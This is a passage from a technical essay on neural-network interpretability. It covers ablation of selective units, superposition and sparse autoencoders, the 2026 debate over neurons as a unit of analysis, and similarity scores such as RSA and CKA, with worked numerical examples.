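Yan and colleagues worked out how far a score from a limited set of images can be from its true value. Suppose an analyst tries out $|C|$ candidate concepts on $n$ images drawn at random. For accuracy, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every one of the measured scores lies within

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true score. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives about 0.02, which is good enough for most purposes. Another popular score, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that the unit responds more strongly to a random image with the concept than to a random image without it. For this score, $r$ has to be divided by $\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$, where $\rho$ is the share of images that contain the concept. If only 10 of the 10,000 images contain it, the margin grows to about 0.73, on a scale that runs from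 0 to 1. The guarantee is then worthless, because ten images are too few to support it.

They also propose a test that works with any method of description. The analyst draws a new set of images from the old one, with replacement, so that some images repeat and others drop out, and then describes the unit again. After 100 repetitions, the analyst reports the most frequent descriptions, as many as it takes to cover at least 95 of the runs. A unit is stable if one description is enough, but not if it takes eight. On ResNet-50, another image classifier, Yan and colleagues compared two methods of description. Network Dissection, which compares the part of the image where the unit is active with regions that people have labelled, gave more stable and more concrete descriptions. CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and captions, gave more varied ones, including abstract terms such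 as "bibliographic".

Under certain assumptions, they can put a lower limit on the probability that the reported set contains the right concept. One assumption is that the right concept is on the list of candidates, so a unit that no listed concept fits will still get a set of descriptions. Resampling also can't detect the problem with neuron 221. The resampled inputs would all still be Quora questions, so "the meaning of songs" might well have come out as perfectly stable. Exposing the problem would have required inputs from other sources.

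### What activates a unit and what the unit does

As with the transistors tuned to pixel brightness, what activates a unit need not indicate its effect. In a transformer, each hidden unit $i$ of an MLP layer adds its activation $a_i$ times a fixed vector $w_i$ to the residual stream. If $u_t$ is the vector with which the model reads off the score for token $t$, then the unit's direct contribution to that score is, apart from rescaling,

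$$a_i \, (w_i \cdot u_t)$$

Tuning describes only the activation, $a_i$. Suppose that a unit has an activation of 4 on text about music and that $w_i \cdot u_t$ is $-0.5$ for the token "song". The unit lowers the score for "song" by 2 points on that text. An analyst who looked only at the unit's strongest examples would call it a music unit and probably expect it to raise the score. Other units may have no noticeable direct effect on any score and affect the output only through later layers, or not at all.

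To find out what a unit contributes, researchers therefore have to examine its outgoing weights or intervene on it. Most studies of whether selective units matter have used ablation, nearly all of them in image classifiers.

### Why overall accuracy and class accuracy disagree

Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time by setting them to zero, a choice that affects the result, and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, close to zero. In a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, it was $-0.428$, so more selective units tended to be less important. Part of that correlation may reflect depth, since units in early layers were both less selective and more damaging to remove. Within individual layers, the correlation was negative mainly in the early layers and absent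 in the later ones. A larger network trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, also showed no sign that selective units mattered more. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods built around highly selective units, including activation maximisation, may be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment and measured accuracy for each class separately. One of their networks sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responds to beds. Ablating this unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Another unit responds to waterfalls, and ablating it lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

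Both results are correct, and simple arithmetic reconciles them. When every class has the same number of test images, the change in overall accuracy is the average of the changes in the $K$ classes:

$$\Delta A = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta A_k$$

A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers average accuracy by $23/365$, or about 0.06 points. Small gains in other classes can cancel even that. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect a specialised unit, and the more specialised the unit, the less of its effect shows.

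With 200 test images per class, one image changes a class's accuracy by half a percentage point, so a search of 365 classes for the largest loss will find some loss whatever the unit does. To account for this, Zhou and colleagues also ablated random directions in the same layer. The worst losses were clearly larger for units than for random directions, which supports their claim that the units specialise.

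It's less clear how well selectivity predicts these losses. Zhou and colleagues describe the correlation between a unit's class selectivity and its worst class loss as particularly strong. Barrett and colleagues put it at about $-0.22$ and call it relatively weak. The sign is negative because a loss counts as a negative change, so ablating more selective units tended to do more damage. Barrett and Morcos co-wrote both the review and the study under challenge, so they were hardly neutral, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation between units. Some highly selective units were critical to a class, but many were not. The sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights, which the selectivity index ignores, predicted both kinds of damage well.

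Zhou and colleagues also used each unit's selectivity for every class to predict which class its removal would hurt most. They were right for 38% of the units in two networks that they had held back for testing. Random guessing among 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time, so tuning does contain information about a unit's role, but the predictions were still wrong for most units.

These losses also vary between trained networks. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports on 20 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Single units mattered much more to certain classes in some of these networks than in others, so a specialised unit in one network is weak evidence that another network has a counterpart.

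### Spare copies and groups of units

If several units do the same job, removing one may do no harm, and an analyst could wrongly infer that the job is unimportant. This may be why the results of single ablations conflict. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study by Amjad and colleagues (2018) that confirmed the findings of Morcos and colleagues for single units, but found selectivity mildly beneficial when many units were removed together. *Much Easier Said Than Done* reports a similar mismatch. Linear classifiers trained on a network's activations identified highly selective units as the most important, yet ablating those units did little damage, and only in some cases.

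Removing a whole group of similar units partly avoids the problem of spare copies. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, studied image networks that had learned without any category labels. The networks had still developed groups of units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words. Silencing different groups impaired recognition in different ways. This is better evidence of specialisation than a single large loss would be, because damage that came merely from removing many units should look much the same whichever group was removed.

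Interventions can also be more informative when the network produces an image and not just a label, because researchers can see both what changed and what didn't. In *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network* (2020), Bau and colleagues examined a classifier and a network that generates pictures of scenes. When they switched off generator units that were active where trees appeared, the trees disappeared from the pictures, but the buildings behind them remained. The units' tuning therefore agreed with the effect of switching them off. Hu and colleagues cite this work as a reason not to dismiss single units in advance.

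### Training a network to do without selectivity

Ablation can only reveal what happens to a network that learned with the unit in place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether networks need to learn selective units in the first place. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \times \text{mean selectivity}$$

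With $\alpha = 0$, training is normal. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. The penalty applies to every layer except the last, whose units must be class-selective because they give the answer.

On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, a penalty on selectivity that cut its mean from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty cut selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy near its original 51.6%. In a second network, trained on an easier set of ten classes, Leavitt and Morcos could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 20 while accuracy fell by about two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting they tried, and at the strongest setting accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to about 25%.

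Penalizing selectivity in single units might only spread it over combinations of units, so that no unit is selective but a weighted sum of units is. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the weighted sum with the highest selectivity. As the penalty rose, even this maximum fell, which suggests that most of the selectivity was gone. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed, which makes sense because the output layer needs the classes to be easy to separate.

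*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* concludes that examining class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring". That conclusion is too strong when the goal is to explain a particular circuit. The experiment shows that networks can learn to classify images with very little class selectivity, but an ordinary network may still use the selective units it has, and the bed unit is a clear example.

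These studies also cover only one sort of selectivity. Morcos and colleagues say they did not test selectivity for features such as edges. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study by Ukita (2018) in which ablating units tuned to line orientation harmed classification more than ablating units without such tuning. Results in language models are mixed. Dalvi and colleagues (2019) found that units selective for linguistic features mattered more than others, but Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) found that removing a well-known "sentiment neuron" had no clear effect.

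### Face units in networks and in brains

The label "face-selective" can apply both to a unit that responds only to faces and to one that responds to everything but slightly more to faces. In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) tested 35 trained image networks with the pictures neuroscientists use to locate face regions in the human brain. They called a unit face-selective if it responded much more strongly to faces than to each of five other categories. Trained networks had such units, but none of 20 untrained networks met the criterion for faces, bodies and scenes.

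They then compared responses to 515 natural photographs. After they corrected for measurement noise, the average response of the brain's main face region correlated almost perfectly between people, with a median of 0.98. The correlation between the best network's face units and the human region was 0.32 lower, partly because the networks' face units exaggerated the difference between human and animal faces. A second standard set of test pictures picked out very different units in the same networks. Neuron 221 had the same problem, and the strict statistical threshold used here doesn't fix it, because it guards against chance and not against a narrow set of inputs.

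Dipani and Ratan Murty also report that category-selective units are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for predicting activity in human brains. When they removed these units and used the remaining ones, the predictions were hardly any worse. Predictions from the selective units alone were considerably worse. They did not test whether the networks need the units to recognise faces. Hu and colleagues, who include Ratan Murty, nevertheless cite the study beside Morcos and colleagues as evidence that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of its importance to a task. The ablation and training experiments are the relevant evidence for that claim.

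Neuroscience has good examples on both sides. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys have mixed selectivity, meaning that they respond to combinations of things, such as a certain picture only during a certain task. As Hu and colleagues recount, Rigotti and colleagues (2013) could still decode what the task required from the population after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for it. Rigotti and colleagues also found that the variety of combinations in the population collapsed on trials where the animals made mistakes, which links that variety to behaviour.

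A small invented example shows why such neurons can be indispensable. Suppose there are two cues, A and B, and two rules, also called A and B, and a unit has an activation of 1 if the cue matches the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Its average activation is 0.5 for each cue and each rule, so its selectivity index is zero for both cue and rule. Now suppose a later unit has to detect a match using a weighted sum of only two inputs, one from a unit tuned to the cue and one from a unit tuned to the rule. Whatever the weights are, the totals for the two matching cases (AA and BB) add up to the same number as the totals for the two mismatched cases (AB and BA), so the matching totals can't both be above a threshold while the mismatched totals are both below it. The later unit could detect a match from the mixed unit alone, but a search for units tuned to the cue or the rule would miss that unit.

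A brain cell's tuning can change within a fraction of a second. The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) reports that cells in the face regions of macaques first respond to images of any object, then quickly switch to responding only to faces. A tuning curve averaged over the whole response would blend the two stages. This error does not arise with the units of an ordinary image classifier, because their tuning is fixed.

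Face cells also provide some of the best evidence that tuning can indicate a role. Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006) electrically stimulated small clusters of cells in monkeys' visual cortex while the monkeys judged whether very noisy pictures showed a face. Stimulating face-selective sites made the monkeys more likely to choose "face", and the effect was stronger at more selective sites. Unlike most ablation studies of networks, the experiment added activity instead of removing it, affected many similar cells at once, and measured the judgement that the cells' tuning suggested they would influence. These differences all favour such a result. The experiment shows that these cells can push the decision towards "face", but not that the monkeys need them to make it. An analyst could run the same test on a network by raising the activations of its face units on noisy pictures and checking whether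 "face" answers increase more for more selective units.

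## Whether the single neuron is the right thing to measure

Researchers who run tuning studies assume that single units are worth describing. Around 2023, many researchers who study language models gave up this assumption and turned to "features", which a second network learns to find in the first one's activations. In the autumn of 2026, several groups argued for going back to neurons, meaning the hidden units of MLP layers. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two questions. The first is whether a person can describe a neuron briefly and correctly, and the second is whether many such descriptions explain what the model does.

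### Polysemantic units and superposition

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) gives the main reason for moving away from single neurons as the unit of analysis, which is that many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated kinds of input. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. No short label fits such a unit, and ablating it may disturb several behaviours.

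The leading explanation has been superposition, in which features can outnumber units because their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, tested the idea on a very small network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were often present, the network kept only the two most important ones and gave them perpendicular directions. When each feature was rarely present, the network stored more than two.

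A regular pentagon shows how five features can fit. Let each feature be an arrow of length 1 from the centre to a corner, so that neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart. To read off a feature, the network measures how far the stored point lies along that feature's arrow. If only feature 1 is present, the five readings are the cosines of the angles between the arrows:

$$1, \quad 0.31, \quad -0.81, \quad -0.81, \quad 0.31$$

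Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negative results with zero leaves only feature 1 above zero, so the network has recovered it correctly. But if features 1 and 3 are present together, their arrows add up to a shorter arrow that points in the direction of feature 2. The readings for features 1, 2 and 3 are 0.19, 0.62 and 0.19. Only feature 2 is above 0.31, so the network outputs feature 2, which is absent, and neither of the two features that are present.

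Such errors matter little if features rarely occur together. If each feature is independently present in 1% of inputs, about 0.1% of inputs contain two or more, compared with 81% if each is present half the time. The pentagon also produces polysemantic units. The first of the two stored numbers is positive for features 1, 2 and 5, so an analyst who recorded only that number would find a unit that responds to three unrelated things.

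A network can have polysemantic units without superposition. If it stores two features in two units, along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes, each unit responds to both features even though the features don't overlap. This is one of three such possibilities in the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, which also covers features that a network encodes nonlinearly. Superposition is therefore one hypothesis about why an observed unit is polysemantic.

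### What sparse autoencoders do, and what they cost

If features are directions that don't line up with units, an analyst needs some way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned features. It takes a vector of activations $h$ and computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

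where $z$ lists how active each feature is and $\hat{h}$ is the attempt to rebuild $h$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of $z$ to zero, for instance by keeping only the 64 largest values. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The list of features, or dictionary, is much longer than $h$: for the small language model GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 numbers, a typical dictionary has 16,384 features. Training reduces the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat{h}$. Analysts can then describe a feature just as they would a neuron, from the inputs that activate it.

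*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) points out that an autoencoder's training rewards a good copy of the activations, which isn't the same as an account of the computation. The copy is also imperfect. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated how much this matters by replacing a model's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's version. Predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that it is hard to convert a drop in prediction quality into computing power accurately, and autoencoders have changed since 2024. But a circuit made of learned features needs copies at several layers, and their errors can add up. A claim about such a circuit therefore applies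 first of all to the model with the copies in place.

The features also depend on the random numbers used to start training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B and found that different random starts shared only 30% of them. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with the same data in the same order. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a direction within about 45 degrees of it. About 52% of the features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

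The unstable features were minor. Many responded to word fragments or punctuation, and removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features. Their individual directions changed from run to run but stayed in much the same region of activation space, so they were not just noise. Each run seemed to use different axes for the same region. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which they had confined to a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but recovered each of those 20 in only about a quarter of the runs.

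The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from a large dictionary into a smaller one. Some improved the smaller one's reconstruction of the model's activations, so it had been missing information. They then trained another autoencoder on the large dictionary's directions and found that many features split into combinations of simpler ones, so the large dictionary doesn't consist of basic parts. To give an invented example, a feature for Paris might split into roughly "France" plus "capital city". Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size that suits the task. That is reasonable for practical work, but hard to reconcile with a claim that the features are the model's own parts.

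Readers of a circuit built from learned features can therefore ask whether its main features reappear when training is repeated from other random starts. A convincing description of a feature can't replace this check. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and found that few features were stable, yet automatic descriptions of the features could still score well.

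### The cat-and-car neuron reconsidered

Neurons have none of these problems, because they are already in the model and there is no copy between them and the output. In early 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons could be as small as circuits made of learned features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects.

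The wider argument began in October 2026 with Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which reinterprets the standard examples of polysemantic units. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had earlier helped to establish those examples and to study the curve detectors. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report on the essay in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. Researchers could test this as they tested the curve detectors. If Cammarata is right, plain drawings of a V should activate the neuron, and cats and cars without the V shape should not.

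The original case for superposition in InceptionV1 also included a circuit in which a car detector fed into several units that mostly detect dogs. Cammarata and other researchers had taken this to mean that the network was storing the car in a combination of dog units, for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later unit uses that combination, and knows of no second published circuit of this kind. In a version of the classifier with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none earlier. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds, but did not mix unrelated things.

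Cammarata offers a different account of language-model neurons that seem to do several jobs. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step extended the last, though someone who looked only at the trained neuron might call these inputs unrelated.

This is good evidence that some famous examples were misread, but it doesn't show that compression never mixes unrelated features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model that allows only a few neurons to be active at a time, which makes most of its neurons easy to describe. The paper also uses the model to trace how compression produces polysemantic units. It is still uncertain how much of this happens in ordinary training.

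### What the new numbers measure

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. The word "pole" reflects a feature of recent models, in which the activation of a neuron is the product of two parts:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the input vector, $g$ and $u$ are lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth function that stays close to zero for negative inputs. The first part works as a gate. When the gate is open, the second part can be positive or negative, so the same neuron can have strong positive activations on one kind of text and strong negative ones on another. Each sign is a pole, and the audit counts the two poles separately, so a neuron with one job per pole may have two jobs.

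The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it depends on the rules for counting. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Whether it has one job depends on how weak an activation the auditors count and how broadly they define a job. Any such figure should be compared with the same audit of random directions, because annotators in the study by Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns in most random directions too. A neuron with one describable job may also have little effect on the output.

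The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), addresses that more directly, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for every token. At each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, rose by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2.0, the typical probability of the right token would have fallen from about 13.5% to 12.8%.

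So most activations at any given token hardly matter to the average prediction. But the remaining neurons differ from token to token, so the test doesn't show that 92.2% of neurons are dispensable. An average over all text can also hide serious damage to a rare ability, just as overall accuracy hid the effect of losing the bed unit.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because the comparison text is random. If a neuron responds only to Colorado, the description "states in the American West" would score almost as well as the correct one, and the mistake would show up only on passages about Utah or Wyoming.

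The 95% figure is also a poor guide to how often a positive prediction would be right in ordinary text. Suppose the description is right for 95% of the passages that strongly activate the neuron and 95% of those that don't, and that 100 passages out of 10,000 strongly activate it. The description would pick out 95 of these, along with 495 of the other 9,900, so only about one in six of the chosen passages would strongly activate the neuron.

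In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues had the model predict the neuron's activation token by token from its description. They then ablated the neuron, put the predicted values in its place, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. Where activations were strong, the predictions repaired 73% of the damage that the procedure could repair. This is better evidence than the 95%, because a description that is wrong about the important activations would repair little. But the test covers only when the neuron is active and how strongly. The model's own weights determine the effect of each predicted value, so a description could score perfectly even if it omitted what the neuron does to the output.

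In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpret neurons from their output, using a tool that translates the vector a neuron adds to the residual stream into words. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in text about a password-cracking program and in text about the Gospels. It contributes "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the inputs leaves out this connection.

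In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This result addresses only part of the older objection that neurons are polysemantic. If a neuron adds "John" both when the text is about a password and when it is about a Gospel, later layers still can't distinguish the two from its output alone. The estimate also depends on the tool used to translate the neuron's output and on which concepts are counted as related.

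Their second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons chosen by what activates them and what they contribute detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour by adding the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. That is impressive given that the neurons need no further training, but successful steering doesn't show that the model uses them the same way when it isn't being steered.

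### More neurons in larger models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each had to keep when allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. In all four families of models that are not mixtures of experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest of these models has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That number also rose in the other three families, by factors between 1.4 and 6.1.

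Both trends are real, and which matters depends on the aim. Explaining everything that goes into a prediction means reading about twenty times as many activations in the largest Gemma model, however tidy each one is. Someone asking only why a model prefers "Mary" to "John" doesn't need most of them, because neurons that keep the sentence grammatical support both names. For that question, the hundred or so neurons for verb agreement are the more relevant comparison.

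The same test suggests two corrections to the 92.2%. First, Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that is active for every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert's neurons, the share of active neurons the model kept was about 18% rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the necessary share to 12%. Second, the router may account for some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. In two other expert models, neurons looked unusually selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens, and a simple grouping of the same tokens made them look almost as selective. Nobody had yet run this check on the model Tigges and colleagues used, whose router depends less on which token it receives.

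### Where superposition might be

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), Linda Linsefors argues that a well-trained transformer compresses features in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons, so those neurons could be readable even though the model uses superposition. Compression is much more necessary in the residual stream. In the smallest GPT-2, 36,864 neurons all add their output to vectors of only 768 numbers, so their output directions have to overlap.

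Compressing the computation as well would create too much noise. Linsefors's earlier theoretical work, *circuits in superposition 2 now with less wrong math*, shows how the noise arises. Active circuits leak a little into inactive ones that share their neurons, and in the next layer this leakage causes errors in the active circuits. A network could use some of its neurons to correct these errors, but Linsefors doubts that this would be worthwhile. Another argument is that a method for splitting MLP layers into working parts finds fewer parts than there are neurons.

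In theory, a layer can compute many more functions than it has neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) constructed an MLP layer that detects, for every pair among $m$ features, whether both are present. It needs only about $m^{2/3}$ neurons, apart from slowly growing factors. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs, and $m^{2/3}$ is 100. The construction proves that neurons can compute in superposition, but not that training leads to it. One trained toy model seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced its advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing.

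Linsefors's proposal would explain several results. The "neurons" that Bolukbasi and colleagues found no more meaningful than random directions were coordinates of the residual stream, where Linsefors expects the crowding. Hidden neurons can remove small amounts of interference, as subtracting 0.31 did in the pentagon. But the evidence for the proposal is still mostly theoretical, and other researchers continue to treat the neurons themselves as polysemantic.

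### From describing neurons to explaining behaviour

The best-known criticisms of Cammarata's essay mostly concern the second question. *Media Monitor* reports the reactions that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall understanding significantly. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

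Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible. Someone could label every neuron correctly and still be unable to predict what the network will do, because that also depends on which neurons influence which, how strongly, and what happens when several are active together.

For a single behaviour, part of a neuron's effect is easy to work out. In the Mary and John sentence, a neuron's direct effect on the margin is its direct contribution to the score for "Mary" minus that for "John". A neuron that promotes "John" would lower the margin if it were active at the last word. We can't tell from its description whether it is active there, or whether its main effect goes through later layers.

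Those later effects may not match the label at all. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), John Hewitt trained a single vector that steered language models towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly he applied it. He also trained two vectors that each steered towards a different task, but whose sum steered towards a third, unrelated one. Ordinary neurons may behave more linearly, since Hewitt trained these vectors to have these effects. But the result means we can't assume that twice the activation always means twice as much of the same concept, or that the effects of two neurons add up in the final answer.

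Some operations are carried out by groups of neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery* cites a finding that 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B together carry out addition. Someone could describe each of these neurons correctly without noticing what they do as a group. The paper searches for such groups automatically. It calls a group necessary if ablating it substantially changes the model's predictions, and sufficient if the predictions stay largely the same when the group is kept and the other MLP neurons in the same layers are removed. Many prompts remain unexplained, either because the search missed the groups or because the computation involves too many neurons.

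Linsefors's proposal also implies that circuits are hard to read straight from the weights. If the residual stream is crowded, the output of one neuron will overlap by accident with the input weights of many others. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that two parts that are never active on the same text can still have a strong connection in the weights, and that this would happen even if analysts had found perfect features. They therefore rate each connection by how much it changes the model's output and whether the change helps. An arrow between two well-described neurons in a circuit diagram needs the same evidence that both are active on the inputs in question and that cutting the connection changes the answer.

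## Comparing and decoding whole populations

An analyst can put off choosing between neurons and learned features by treating a layer's activations as a single object. Similarity scores measure how closely two layers match in which inputs they represent as similar. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on the activations, test whether a layer contains a particular piece of information. Because neither method intervenes on the network, researchers can easily apply both to thousands of layers, but neither can show by itself how the network computes its answer.

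### From a table of distances to a score

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues used to compare humans and monkeys, correlates two tables of distances. Each table holds the distances between one system's activation vectors for every pair of $N$ shared inputs, $N(N-1)/2$ in all. These distances capture which distinctions between inputs a representation emphasises and which it plays down (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, 2014). According to *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), the original proposal was a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances. *ReSi* (2024) describes the method more generally, with one function for comparing inputs within a system and another for comparing the tables, so two papers that both report "RSA" may have computed different quantities.

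The other common score is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) applied to networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Its linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

Here $X$ holds the activations of one layer, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and $Y$ holds those of the other layer. The analyst first centers the activations by subtracting each unit's mean. $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator is therefore, up to a constant factor, the sum of the squared covariances between every unit in one layer and every unit in the other. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. Kornblith and colleagues show that the same numerator comes from multiplying two tables of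 similarities between inputs, entry by entry, and summing the products, so CKA is closely related to RSA.

Both scores stay the same if the units are reordered, or if all the activation vectors are rotated together, shifted by the same amount, or multiplied by the same positive number. For RSA, this assumes straight-line distances and an ordinary correlation. Both scores change if only one unit's activations grow.

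### Identical outputs, different scores

That last change can leave a network's behaviour exactly as it was. Suppose that a hidden layer has two units, and that inputs A, B and C produce the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Someone now multiplies the first unit's activation by ten, and divides by ten every weight through which the next layer reads it. A unit in the next layer that used to add up $w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2$ now computes

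$$\frac{w_1}{10}\,(10\,h_1) + w_2 h_2 = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2$$

so every later activation and every output stays the same. The distances do not:

| Pair of inputs | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.41 | 10.05 |
| A and C | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B and C | 1.00 | 10.00 |

The correlation between the two columns is only about 0.50. A rank correlation gives 0.87 and linear CKA about 0.80.

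Real networks allow this change. If a unit replaces negative values with zero, multiplying its incoming weights and offset by ten multiplies its activation by ten. The gated neurons of recent language models can also be rescaled, since scaling the weights $u$ in $\text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x)$ scales the activation by the same factor. Replacing the first unit with a hundred copies, each with a hundredth of its outgoing weight, would change the distances exactly as the tenfold stretch does.

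An analyst could switch to a score that stretching doesn't affect. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds weighted sums of one layer's units that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the other's. It gives a perfect 1 here, but it would also give 1 for any other two sets of three points in a plane, as long as neither set lies on a line. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that a score unaffected by any reversible linear change can't distinguish between representations that have at least as many units as there are inputs. They also argue that scale is informative, since networks trained from different random starts develop similar large directions of variation. But this is a regularity of training, and the example shows that the outputs needn't depend on it.

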